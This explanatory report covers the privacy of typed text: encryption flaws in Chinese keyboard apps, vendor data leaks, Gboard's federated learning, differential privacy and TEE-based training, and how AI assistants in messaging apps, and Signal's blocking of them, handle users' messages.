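Encryption scrambles text using a secret number called a key. Most websites use TLS, a standard method that lets two computers agree on a new key without revealing it to anyone watching. Most of the vulnerable keyboards instead used encryption their developers had designed themselves, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the text. Anyone who found that key could read everything encrypted with it.

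| Keyboard | Protection in 2023 | Who could read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Keyboard, Chinese edition | None | Anyone watching the network |
| iFlytek for Android | A key calculated from the time, which the app sent unencrypted | Anyone watching who knew the method |
| Baidu for Windows, and Baidu versions on Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO and Honor devices | Keys protected by another key that was the same in every copy | Anyone watching who had studied the app |
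| QQ Pinyin (Tencent), and Sogou versions on Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo phones | A flawed method that Citizen Lab had exposed in Tencent's Sogou keyboard in 2023 | An attacker who also sent messages to Sogou's server |
| Baidu for Android and iPhone | A stronger home-made method with weaknesses | Nobody, as far as Citizen Lab could show |
| Huawei | TLS | Nobody, as far as Citizen Lab could show |

For most of these apps, an eavesdropper only had to record the traffic to be able to decode what people typed. Recording leaves no trace, and someone who had stored old recordings could decode them years later. Fixing an app protects only what people type afterwards.

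Citizen Lab estimates that up to a billion people were at risk, including users of the Sogou keyboard it had studied the year before. Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek together had more than 95% of the Chinese market for separately installed keyboards, and Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, whose default keyboards were also vulnerable, sold nearly half of China's smartphones in 2023. The estimate is an upper limit because it includes people who had refused the cloud features, whose text never left the phone.

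It is not known whether anyone exploited the flaws, but spying is plausible. Leaked documents show that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, had used a similar weakness in UC Browser, a Chinese web browser, to collect information about its users. Citizen Lab argues that such agencies had both the ability and a strong motive to read the keyboards' traffic.

The researchers doubt that the Chinese government planted the flaws. The text was already going to servers in China, where the government could obtain it, and a deliberate weakness that foreign agencies could also use would be a poor one. They think it more likely that many developers made the same mistake independently. All the vulnerable keyboards date from before 2013, when TLS was less common, and some developers may have distrusted a system run mostly by Western organisations. Neither reason explains why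 they still hadn't switched to TLS a decade later.

### What the companies fixed

Citizen Lab reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing, and by 1 April 2024 it could no longer read text from any of the keyboards except Honor's and QQ Pinyin. Some fixes were easy. iFlytek didn't answer two emails in English, but after the researchers added a short summary in Chinese, the company fixed the problem within a day by changing a server setting.

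In other cases a fix existed but did not easily reach people's phones. Honor referred the researchers to Baidu, which made its keyboard, and Honor's app store offered no update for the phone they tested. Samsung's app store required an account before it would update a keyboard. QQ Pinyin was still available to download, although it had received no updates since 2020.

More apps may have had the same flaws. Citizen Lab found 43 other apps that contained the addresses of the Sogou or Baidu servers, though it didn't test them and some weren't keyboards. Tencent asked for three extra months to make fixes before the Sogou part of the list was published, which suggests that many of those apps were vulnerable.

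The day after publication, Baidu replied that it had missed the earlier emails. It said it had finished the fix for Honor in September 2023 and that Honor was sending it out gradually with system updates. That is consistent with Citizen Lab's finding, because phones that hadn't received the update would still be vulnerable. Baidu also said its standard version had never had "such security issues", although the researchers had decoded text from its ordinary Windows app.

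Baidu defended its home-made encryption as faster than TLS because the phone can send text without first exchanging messages with the server, which it said helps in subways and remote areas. Citizen Lab objected that the app can use the same key for more than a day, so identical text may produce identical encrypted output. If Baidu's secret key leaked, anyone who had recorded the encrypted text could decode it. Baidu is right that nobody had shown a way to read the text, but Huawei was already using TLS for the same purpose.

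Citizen Lab sent Baidu a detailed response in May 2024. Nobody seems to have published a new test of these keyboards since then, so it isn't clear how many old phones still use the vulnerable versions.

### Leaks from the vendors' own servers

Encrypting data on its way to a server doesn't protect it if the vendor leaves the server open. In December 2017 a security company found an unprotected database belonging to ai.type, a predictive keyboard. The Register's *Data-slurping keyboard app makes Mongo mistake with user data* (2017) reported that the database held 577 gigabytes of data on more than 31 million users, including names, email addresses, locations and links to social media profiles.

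The database also held 373 million names and phone numbers from the contact lists of more than six million users, roughly 60 per user. Most of those contacts had probably never used the ai.type keyboard, and their details were there because someone they knew had installed it.

InfoWatch's *Virtual keyboard app exposes personal data of 31 million users*, repeating a report by the news site ZDNet, describes a table of more than 8.6 million pieces of typed text. Some contained email addresses together with their passwords, although the company had promised not to learn from password fields. The table had fewer entries than the app had users, so it can't have held everything people typed, but even a small sample can do harm if it contains a password.

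In 2016, some SwiftKey customers saw unexpected words among their suggestions, apparently from other people's synced data, and the company suspended syncing. It said the problem affected only a limited number of people and that the app was safe to use (MacRumors, 2016). The fault involved no attacker, so a service that stores many people's personal models can leak private data just by sending one to the wrong phone.

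### When a government asks the vendor

Citizen Lab's work concerned eavesdroppers, and the fixes it obtained don't stop Chinese keyboard companies from reading what reaches their servers or the Chinese government from demanding that data. The Japanese government had published similar privacy concerns about Baidu's cloud-based keyboard in 2013, before the study.

Governments outside China may also be able to obtain users' data. Samsung says in its policy that it may disclose personal information to governments for law enforcement, national security or counterterrorism, and that it transfers users' data to South Korea. American companies must obey American court orders. What a government can get depends mainly on what the vendor has kept, so a SwiftKey user's backed-up personal model is easier to obtain than one that exists only on a phone.

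For people at risk, Citizen Lab's *Chinese Keyboard App Vulnerabilities Explained* recommends a keyboard that isn't cloud-based, such as Gboard or Apple's own, because a vendor can't hand over text it never received. But an update could change what a keyboard sends, whether by the vendor's choice or a government's order. On an iPhone, refusing a third-party keyboard Full Access protects the user even then, because the phone blocks the keyboard's network connection.

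## Can a keyboard learn from private typing without exposing it?

A keyboard can learn common words and phrases from millions of people while revealing very little about any one of them, provided the company runs its training system as it describes. Until recently, outsiders had almost no way to check whether it did. In September 2026, Google described a new system for Gboard that outsiders can inspect much more closely. But phones must upload the typed text itself, in encrypted form, and its security depends on processor features that researchers have already found ways to attack.

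### Why companies want the text

A language model becomes outdated as language changes unless it is trained on newer text. Abouelenin and colleagues explain that privacy rules limited the typing data behind SwiftKey's older models to 2018 or earlier, and that those models handled recent language poorly. The word "Covid", for example, would not appear in data that ends in 2018.

Public web pages are easier to collect than private typing, but people don't text their friends the way web pages are written, and the SwiftKey team found that models trained only on general text performed poorly. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) cite evidence from Google that a keyboard still needs data from its users' typing to predict well, even when engineers have huge web collections and models with billions of parameters.

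A keyboard can improve in some ways without learning from anyone's typing. According to Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, Gboard's Spanish dictionary now draws on a vetted word list from the Real Academia Española, which maintains standard Spanish but is unlikely to keep up with teenagers' slang.

### Training on the phone

Google introduced *federated learning* in 2016, and Gboard was one of the first products to use it. Google sends the model to users' phones, which send back updates to the model based on what people type.

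*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how a round of training works. The server picks hundreds or thousands of phones that are charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. Each phone downloads the current model, uses it to predict each next word in its owner's recent typing, and adjusts the model's numbers so that the predictions would have been slightly better. It then uploads only the changes, called an *update*. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts again with other phones. A model for one language has a few million numbers and takes a thousand rounds or more to train.

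Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) report in *Applied Federated Learning* that Gboard's federated model for suggesting the next word did better than one trained on text that Google collected on its servers.

### Reading words back out of an update

A model update contains no sentences, but it can reveal what someone typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) of Trinity College Dublin rebuilt typed text by comparing the model a phone received with the one it sent back.

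The last layer of Gboard's model had a separate number for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Training raises the probability of the words someone typed and lowers the rest, so the numbers for the typed words move in the opposite direction from the others. When researchers trained the model on "learning online is not so private", exactly six numbers moved this way, one for each word in the sentence.

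To recover the order, they had the updated model build sentences from the recovered words, always choosing the most likely next word. They then kept the sentences that were much more probable under the updated model than under the original. The sentences someone actually typed tend to rank high because the model has just trained on them.

Suliman and Leith tested this attack on groups of 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a public collection of American text messages. They recovered the words accurately at every group size, and they recovered the sentences more accurately the longer the model had trained. Random noise added on the phone stopped the attack only when there was enough to make the model useless.

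The researchers used the real Gboard model but simulated the updates rather than intercepting anyone's typing. The attack also needs one person's separate update, which Google's server receives but a network eavesdropper normally can't read. Words outside the dictionary, such as rare surnames and slang, come back as blanks. Even so, the experiment shows that keeping the text on the phone doesn't by itself keep it from the company. In 2022, Google relied on internal rules to prevent anyone there from doing this. The service didn't store individual updates, and staff had no access to them.

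### Hiding one phone in the sum

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the total of many updates without seeing any individual update. In the classic version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Take a single number in the model and three phones:

| Phone | Real change | Random numbers | What the server receives |
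|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +17 | 60 |
| B | 5 | −40, +9 | −26 |
| C | −2 | −17, −9 | −28 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets the correct total of 6, but 60 tells it nothing useful about A's real change.

Researchers at Google proposed secure aggregation in 2016, but Gboard's first language model to use it, for American English, didn't come out until June 2023. The method therefore wasn't protecting people's text when Suliman and Leith published their attack.

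It also depends on the server following the rules. Suliman and Leith point out that Google runs both the server and the directory through which phones find each other's keys. A dishonest operator could invent phones B and C, then subtract their known changes of 5 and −2 from the total to get A's 3. Google's own white paper also states the condition that the server and enough of the phones must behave honestly.

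Even an accurate total can reveal what one person typed. If someone types an unusual phrase hundreds of times, the finished model may learn it and suggest it to strangers. Anyone can also extract the model from a phone, as the Dublin researchers did. Preventing such leaks requires limiting how much the model can learn from any one person.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* sets such a limit. It compares two imaginary training runs, one with a particular phone's text and one without it, and requires the results to be nearly indistinguishable. McMahan, Xu and Zhang give the formal definition:

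P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

M is the training process, D is everyone's data, and D′ is the same data with one phone's whole contribution blanked out. S is any set of possible results, such as "models that complete 'my PIN is' with 4071". The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which Gboard sets at 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Apart from δ, if ε is 0, the phone's text makes no difference, and if ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with that text as without it.

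Training meets this limit in two steps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe both.

*Clipping* limits how much one phone can contribute. The phone treats the millions of numbers in its update as a vector and scales them down if the vector's length exceeds a cap. The cap for the British English model was 5, so a phone whose update had length 20 would multiply every number in it by a quarter.

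*Noise* hides whatever remains. The server adds up at least 6,500 clipped updates, then adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every number in the total. Gboard's engineers usually set the typical size of the noise at seven times the cap, making it 35 for British English. If 6,500 phones each raise one of the model's numbers by 0.1, the total is 650 and the noise barely matters. If only one phone raises that number, by the maximum of 5, the noise hides the change. Newer versions choose each round's noise to partly cancel the noise from earlier rounds, which makes the final model more accurate at the same level of privacy.

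The model can learn "love to my mam" from the thousands of people who type it, but should learn almost nothing from a phrase that only one person types. The guarantee covers each device's contribution, so it doesn't protect a secret that ten thousand people discuss. Protection also weakens quickly as more devices hold the same secret. If it is on the phones of four family members, the privacy budget, in the unit Google uses, can be up to 16 times as large. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two devices.

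That unit is called zCDP and written ρ (rho), and a lower ρ means stronger privacy. It suits bell-curve noise, and the budgets of several training runs add up. ρ depends partly on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between, so languages with fewer phones tend to get weaker protection. Brazilian Portuguese had an estimated 16.6 million eligible phones, each taking part at most three times, and its next-word model had a ρ of 0.45. European Portuguese had 0.83 million, each taking part up to eight times, and its model's ρ was 1.86, about four times as high.

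Google adopted these techniques gradually. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that federated learning offered no formal guarantee of anonymity from 2017 to 2020. Gboard got its first model with such a guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69.

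All of these guarantees depended on Google adding the noise on its own servers, where nobody outside the company could watch.

### Google's 2026 system

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, in which phones upload their encrypted training text instead of calculating updates. Google's servers then do the training inside *trusted execution environments*, or TEEs.

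A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the owner of the computer it runs on. Normally, whoever controls a server can read everything in its memory. Google uses TEEs made by AMD and Intel. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version encrypts the program's memory with a key that a separate security processor on the chip creates and never releases in readable form. The server's operator can stop the program, but sees only scrambled data and can't alter it without the chip detecting the change.

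The chip can also prove what software it is running, a process called *attestation*. When the protected program starts, the security processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's software and signs a report containing that fingerprint, using a key derived from values built into the chip at the factory. Someone elsewhere can check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.

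Google's system uses these features as follows:

1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the whole training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
3. The phone encrypts its text, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to TEEs whose software matches the policy.
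5. The program trains the model inside those TEEs, with differential privacy, and hands Google only the resulting models.

The keys also expire, after 30 days in the researchers' example, though the key service enforces this only on a "best-effort basis". If a server fails in round 206 and the last published model is from round 200, a new server may resume from round 200 or later but may not repeat earlier rounds. Repeating one would produce a second copy of the same result with different noise, and comparing the two would reveal more than either alone.

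Collecting the text first lets Google plan the training. In the old system, Google had to use whichever phones were available, and phones that were often plugged in took part more. The table compares the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones contributing to a Japanese model | 8.5 million, over 38 days | 17.8 million, over about 6 days |
| Most times one phone took part (English model, 5,000 rounds) | 8 | 3 |
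| Fewest rounds between one phone's turns (same model) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Privacy budget ρ of the English model in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Time to train the English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Gboard's decoder uses the English model to find and rank candidate words. When Google compared versions of the model on groups of 3.5 million phones, typing speed and the Words Modified Ratio stayed about the same. People therefore got a model with a third of the privacy budget and no measurable change in their typing, although the ratio misses errors that nobody notices. The shorter training time could matter more in the long run because it lets Google keep up with new phrases.

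Google had already reached a similar privacy budget with its June 2023 model for suggesting the next word in American English, which had a ρ of 0.25 with secure aggregation. The new system's bigger advance is that outsiders can check how the program limits the budget.

### How strong is the guarantee?

To compare budgets with other companies' figures, ρ has to be turned into ε. A standard formula gives an upper limit:

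ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is about 23, so a ρ of 0.215 gives an ε of about 4.7 and a ρ of 0.641 gives about 8.3. More exact calculations give somewhat lower values. For a ρ of 0.61, Xu and colleagues report an ε of 7.31, where the formula gives 8.1.

Google Research calls an ε of 10 "reasonable" and an ε of 1 "strong", so the new model falls in between. The usual criticism of such budgets is that e^ε grows very fast. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Google used a particular phone's text and then studies the finished model. The table shows how sure the attacker could become in the worst case the budget allows, ignoring δ.

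| ε | How much likelier a result can be with the phone's text | Attacker's belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 3% |
| 4.7 | 110 times | 53% |
| 8.3 | 4,000 times | 98% |

Read this way, a budget of 8.3 promises very little, and even 4.7 allows a faint suspicion to become an even bet.

However, the worst case is extremely unlikely, because with δ set at one in ten billion, ε has to cover all but the rarest draws of the noise. A fairer way to picture ordinary risk is to imagine that Google flips a coin to decide whether to include one phone's text. An attacker who knows everyone else's text and sees every version of the model then has to guess how the coin landed. For bell-curve noise, the best possible attacker is right with probability Φ(√(ρ/2)), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. That is at most 71% for a ρ of 0.641 and at most 63%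 for 0.215, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Real attackers know far less. According to Xu and colleagues, the US Census Bureau accepted a ρ above 2.6 for the 2020 census, which would allow the best attacker to be right at least 87% of the time.

A better reason for caution is that each published budget covers one model. If Google trained four English models in a year on typing from the same phones, each with a ρ of 0.215, the total ρ would be 0.86, which the formula converts to an ε of about 9.8. Faster training makes frequent retraining easier, so users would learn more from a yearly budget than from a budget for each model.

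Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the finished model, but Suliman and Leith's attack works on single updates before the server adds any noise. In the new system, those updates exist only inside the TEEs, so protection against the attack depends on the TEEs.

### SwiftKey and Apple

Microsoft's published method for SwiftKey offers weaker protection. Abouelenin and colleagues first trained a small model on web pages and Twitter posts, then refined it on 628 million sentences from 6.8 million users. They used differential privacy but not federated learning, so Microsoft's systems handled the text. Before training, they replaced names and similar details with a placeholder. They aimed for an ε of 14 and a δ of 10⁻⁸, both looser than Google's. An ε of 14 allows a result to be 1.2 million times as likely with someone's text as without it.

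People also contributed very unequally, with some typing about 67,000 of the sentences and others only 20. Abouelenin and colleagues allowed each person at most one sentence in each batch of about 64,000, but chose sentences without regard to how many a person had typed. Heavy typists would therefore appear in nearly every batch and light typists in very few. Whether an ε of 14 holds for the heaviest typists depends on how the engineers counted those extra appearances.

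The SwiftKey figures also show how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. With text from 1.9 million users, the model guessed the next word correctly 17.05% of the time without differential privacy and 16.31% with it. With 6.8 million users, the figures were 17.27% and 17.17%. Hiding each person in a larger group reduces accuracy less, which gives companies with many users an advantage over small ones.

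Apple also built a federated learning system. Daly, Xiao and colleagues say it led to models for the iPhone's keyboard and Siri's speech recognition, but they give no privacy budget for these models, so they can't be compared on that measure. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, like Google's new system, runs protected software on servers, but it answers one user's request at a time, while Google's system trains a shared model on millions of users' text.

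### More to check, more to lose

Under Gboard's old system, people could opt out of training or, with a lot of effort, examine the software on their own phones, but they couldn't inspect the server. Now anyone can read the training program in the public log and check whether it clips and adds noise, even if their own phone never takes part. Google can't quietly switch to a different program, because text already on its servers can be used only under the old policy, and phones check that any new policy is in the log before they upload more.

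Google can load settings while the program runs and keep part of the processing of each user's data secret, so auditors can see only how the program uses these inputs. Public code protects people only if somebody competent reads it, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues don't report any outside audit.

The larger drawback is that the text itself now leaves the phone. In the old system, someone who captured an update had to reconstruct the typing from it, with blanks for unusual words. Someone who broke into the new system's TEEs could read the training text of millions of people directly. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that a related system's guarantees are "subject to the correctness of" the TEEs.

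Asad and colleagues list what relying on a trusted execution environment (TEE) involves. Users must trust AMD's manufacturing, its security processor and its handling of keys. Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it has bugs. The chip's timing and other side effects can leak hints about the data. The most awkward limit is that the design doesn't protect against skilled physical tampering with a running machine, and researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind. Users therefore also have to trust whoever houses the servers, which in cloud computing is usually the company the TEE is supposed to keep out.

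Attestation can also fail. Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that attackers can forge attestation reports from AMD's first generation of these chips. A phone that relied on a forged report could send its text to an unprotected machine. Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limits, but don't say which generation Google uses.

Which system is safer depends on the threat. The new one protects better against a curious employee or an unannounced change to the server's software. Under the old system, only Google's internal rules guarded against these. The old system exposed less to an attacker who could physically tamper with the servers. Such an attack is probably the less realistic threat for most people, but if it succeeded it could expose far more text at once.

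Some designs fall in between. Meta's system leaves the text on the phone and uses TEEs only to add up the updates. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a method that combines TEEs with cryptographic aggregation, so privacy doesn't depend on the hardware alone. Google designed it for gathering statistics. Training a language model this way would be harder, because every phone would have to contribute millions of numbers in each round, and secure aggregation had already made Gboard's training noticeably slower in 2023.

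## What can an AI assistant in a messaging app read?

An assistant that summarises a chat or drafts a reply has to read the conversation, including other people's messages. Apple, Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have built servers that should let an AI model process messages without the company being able to read them. These servers use the same kind of sealed processor as Gboard's new training system. But many assistants still run on ordinary servers, and the other people in a chat usually don't learn that an assistant has read their messages.

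### Other people's words

A keyboard mostly handles what its owner types. When a friend asks "What are you bringing?", auto-correction can change "sopu" to "soup" in the reply without reading the question, but an assistant that drafts the reply needs the question. It will do better with the earlier messages too, since they may show that someone else is already bringing soup.

Some features read only what other people wrote. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* introduces a tool that summarizes the unread messages in a chat. Those messages all come from other people, so the tool doesn't process the words of the person who asks for the summary.

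Assistants that come with the phone can read more. Over the past year, Google and Apple have both released features that can read the contents of apps, partly by analysing the screen, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). Google calls this "Intelligent Screen Context", and Apple calls its versions "Onscreen Awareness" and "Visual Intelligence". An assistant may therefore read messages in an app that has no AI features of its own.

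### Where the text goes

The table follows the companies' own accounts.

| Feature | Text it reads | Where the AI runs | Kept or used for training | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Message Summaries | Unread messages | Meta's sealed servers | Meta says neither | No |
| WhatsApp Writing Help | The user's draft | Meta's sealed servers | Meta says neither | No |
| Magic Compose in Google Messages | Up to 20 earlier messages | Google's servers, or the phone on some models | Google says neither | Runs when the user asks |
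| Gemini in Gmail | The email thread | Google's ordinary servers | Gmail stores the mail anyway; Google says it doesn't train Gemini on it | Yes in the US, no in the EU |
| Apple's notification summaries | Incoming messages | The phone | Text stays on the phone | Comes with Apple Intelligence |
| Siri AI and Apple's writing tools | Drafts, earlier messages, the screen | The phone or Apple's sealed servers | Apple says neither | Comes with Apple Intelligence |

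Writing Help suggests other wordings for a message, and WhatsApp's *Get the tone of your message right with Private Writing Help* stresses that this feature and the summaries are optional. Both use a system called Private Processing. Chats with Meta AI, the chatbot inside WhatsApp, work differently. According to the Malayalam-language Indian news outlet Madhyamam (2026), some of WhatsApp's AI chats lack the protection given to messages between friends. Users may find it hard to tell Meta AI from the features that use Private Processing, particularly as WhatsApp adds features that combine the two. Sobotka (2026), in *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme*, reported that WhatsApp was testing Side Chat, which lets someone consult Meta AI privately about one conversation.

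In 2023, Google Messages added Magic Compose, which drafts replies in various styles. Google said at the time that the feature sent up to 20 earlier messages to its servers, even from end-to-end encrypted chats, and that Google didn't store them or train on them. Some phones can now run it without a server. Gmail is a simpler case because Google's servers already hold the mail, so a Gemini summary puts it to a new use without sending it to another company.

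Google's general assistant, the Gemini app, has had looser rules. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, when people used Gemini to write and send a WhatsApp message, Google by default kept a copy in their Gemini history, where human reviewers could see it and Google could use it to train its products. With the history turned off, Google still kept the text for 72 hours. Gemini couldn't read incoming WhatsApp or Signal messages unless the user gave it access to notifications. EFF found nothing in Google's documentation about what the company then did with the text. When EFF asked, Google replied only that it protects users' data and gives them controls.

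Apple documented its notification summaries better, and EFF accepted that the phone produces them itself. But when a user dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the message and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's servers. Apple said it didn't keep the transcript unless the user had agreed. EFF's review predates Siri AI, so this may have changed on iOS 27.

Counting AI features doesn't show these differences. In June 2026, TechRadar's *How much data does your favorite messaging app collect?* reported that 90% of messaging apps now include AI that puts privacy at risk. The figure matches the one in Surfshark's *Is your messaging app private and secure?* (October 2025), which looked at ten iPhone apps, so 90% means nine apps. Surfshark sells VPNs, which encrypt a user's internet traffic, so it benefits commercially when people worry about privacy. Its scoring records whether an app has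 AI features but doesn't separate features that run on the phone from those that send chats to a company that keeps them. A VPN wouldn't help with either, since the app reads the messages before any traffic leaves the phone.

### How a sealed-server request works

Business Today's *WhatsApp to soon use AI to summarise your chats* (2025) describes the path of a WhatsApp request. In outline:

1. The app shows that it is a genuine copy of WhatsApp, using credentials that don't identify the user.
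2. A relay run by another company passes the request on, so Meta doesn't see the phone's internet address.
3. The phone checks what software the server is running and connects only if it recognises the software.
4. The phone encrypts the messages with keys that Meta doesn't have, and sends them.
5. The AI model works on the text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and returns the result.

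According to TecnetOne's *WhatsApp launches Private Processing to Enable AI Features*, Meta says the system then deletes the messages and keeps only technical measurements that don't identify anyone.

The first two steps protect against an attacker who has broken into one server and wants a particular person's messages. If no request carries a name or an address, the attacker can't pick out that person's requests and steer them to the compromised server. Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, uses the same two measures. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes it as meant for text as sensitive as end-to-end encrypted messages and screen contents. Its first uses were more modest. They were Magic Cue, which makes timely suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and transcript summaries in the Recorder app.

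Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. In 2026 Apple began running its most demanding requests on Google's cloud, using Intel and NVIDIA processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered one unnoticed. For the parts that could leak users' data, proof of what software is running must also come from at least two independent vendors. A forged report from a single maker's chip, like those Shen and Qin produced for AMD's first generation, therefore shouldn't be enough to pass a phone's checks.

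### What an outsider can check

All three companies publish fingerprints of their server software, so a phone can reject any server running different software. A fingerprint is useful to researchers only if they can also examine the software it identifies, and the companies differ in how much they allow this, as Daly and colleagues also note.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
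|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | Apple publishes the compiled programs | Outside auditors can inspect key parts | Meta has opened some of the source code |
| Access for independent researchers | Tools, and live servers in a research mode | Rewards for finding flaws planned | Rewards for finding flaws |
| Outside reviews | Ernst & Young | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

Apple offers researchers the most access because it lets them test a working server. It promised the same access on Google's cloud, but said that the new servers would reach their full protections only gradually over the summer of 2026. Apple (2026) published an Ernst & Young report on the controls over the system that sets up the servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026. An audit like that tests whether a company follows its stated procedures, not whether someone could get messages out.

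Meta records its fingerprints on a ledger that an outside organisation keeps, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). This stops Meta from quietly rewriting the record. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta also promised to extend its bug bounty to cover the system and to publish a detailed design paper.

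Google's system required the most trust from users when it launched in November 2025. Its servers checked one another against reference values that Google held internally, and a phone accepted a server that could show Google had approved it. Google said later versions would let experts inspect the evidence. Pixel owners could at least see in their phone's network log when the phone had used the service.

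The main outside evidence on Google's system is a review that Google commissioned from NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, which assigned ten consultants and 100 person-days to it. They examined the overall design, the encryption and the hardened version of Google's AI chips. They did not examine the phone apps or the AMD technology that seals the other servers, so they couldn't have found a weakness in that technology. They found that, under certain conditions, timing patterns in the relay could reveal who had sent a request, but this doesn't show that anyone could read users' text. *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google rated the risk low because so many people use the relay at once.

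Apple's phones accept any software Apple approves, so publishing the software for full inspection can't stop Apple from approving a worse version, whether by choice or under a government order. Publishing it does mean that someone outside Apple could notice.

### Is the chat still end-to-end encrypted?

Kunal Shah, WhatsApp's chief executive, said in November that the app would use more AI while personal messages and calls stayed end-to-end encrypted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026). This is true in the sense that the encryption between the two phones is the same as before. The recipient's phone decrypts the message, then encrypts a copy for the sealed server. But end-to-end encryption is also supposed to shut out every other device, and here a third machine reads the message. People disagree about whether that machine counts as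 a third party if its operator can't see inside.

*How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), by Mallory Knodel, Andrés Fábrega and colleagues at New York University and Cornell, argues that training shared models on encrypted messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. According to the paper, processing messages to answer one user's request can be compatible, if the phone does the work wherever possible and if, when it can't, no third party can see the text or use it for anything else. The paper also recommends that such features be off by default. WhatsApp's summaries meet these standards reasonably well, but they fall short on doing the work on the phone where possible. Apple's phones already summarise notifications themselves. WhatsApp also has to work on cheap phones that can't run a good model, but it could do the work locally on those that can.

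Signal, the non-profit messaging app, rejects the companies' reassurance more broadly. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Whittaker, Signal's president, has called AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data. *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Signal's argument in November that sealed servers aren't enough to protect privacy, because the companies that run the phone's operating system still decide which privacy guarantees to offer. The argument is strongest against assistants that read the screen. WhatsApp can decide how its own summaries work and who may use them, but Signal has no say in what Siri AI or Gemini does with a Signal chat that someone has open.

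Someone who breaks into a messaging company's server gets only scrambled text if the messages are end-to-end encrypted. Breaking into a sealed server would expose readable messages, though probably only those it is processing at the time, since all three companies say they discard the text after each request. That is less than an attacker could get from Gboard's training system, where encrypted text can wait on the servers for weeks.

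### Signal's block

On 20 November Signal announced that its phone apps would try by default to stop AI assistants from reading chats. On iOS 27 the app blocks screenshots, which Siri AI would otherwise use to read the chat. On Android the app turns on its existing "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Pogorelec tested the feature by taking a screenshot and got an image of the Signal logo on a white background.

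Signal had done something similar on Windows in 2025. Microsoft's Recall feature takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database on the computer, so it could keep the text of messages that senders had set to disappear.

*Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Whittaker calls the new remedy "incomplete". An agent could still find message content among the files on the phone. *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) notes that accessibility functions are another possible route. An operating system can't simply block these functions, because they have to read the screen to be useful to a blind person. Signal couldn't protect its Mac app in the same way, and advises Mac users to add Signal to Siri's list of excluded apps.

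The block also prevents people from taking an ordinary screenshot of a Signal chat unless they turn the block off. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let an app refuse AI access to its screen, files and notifications without losing normal functions, and to document how their assistants handle data. Its developers spent months investigating Android and iOS because public documentation was lacking. Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Smalley, and Apple didn't immediately respond.

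### The other person in the chat

In Reuter's example, Uncle Dieter has an AI assistant summarise the family group chat. The assistant reads the other members' messages even if they have chosen an encrypted app and turned off every AI feature.

The risk that someone else will use an assistant on a chat grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a one in ten chance of doing so in a given week. In a two-person conversation, the chance that the other person does is 10%. In a group of 20, the chance that at least one of the other 19 does is 86%, so one careful person can do very little to prevent it in a large group.

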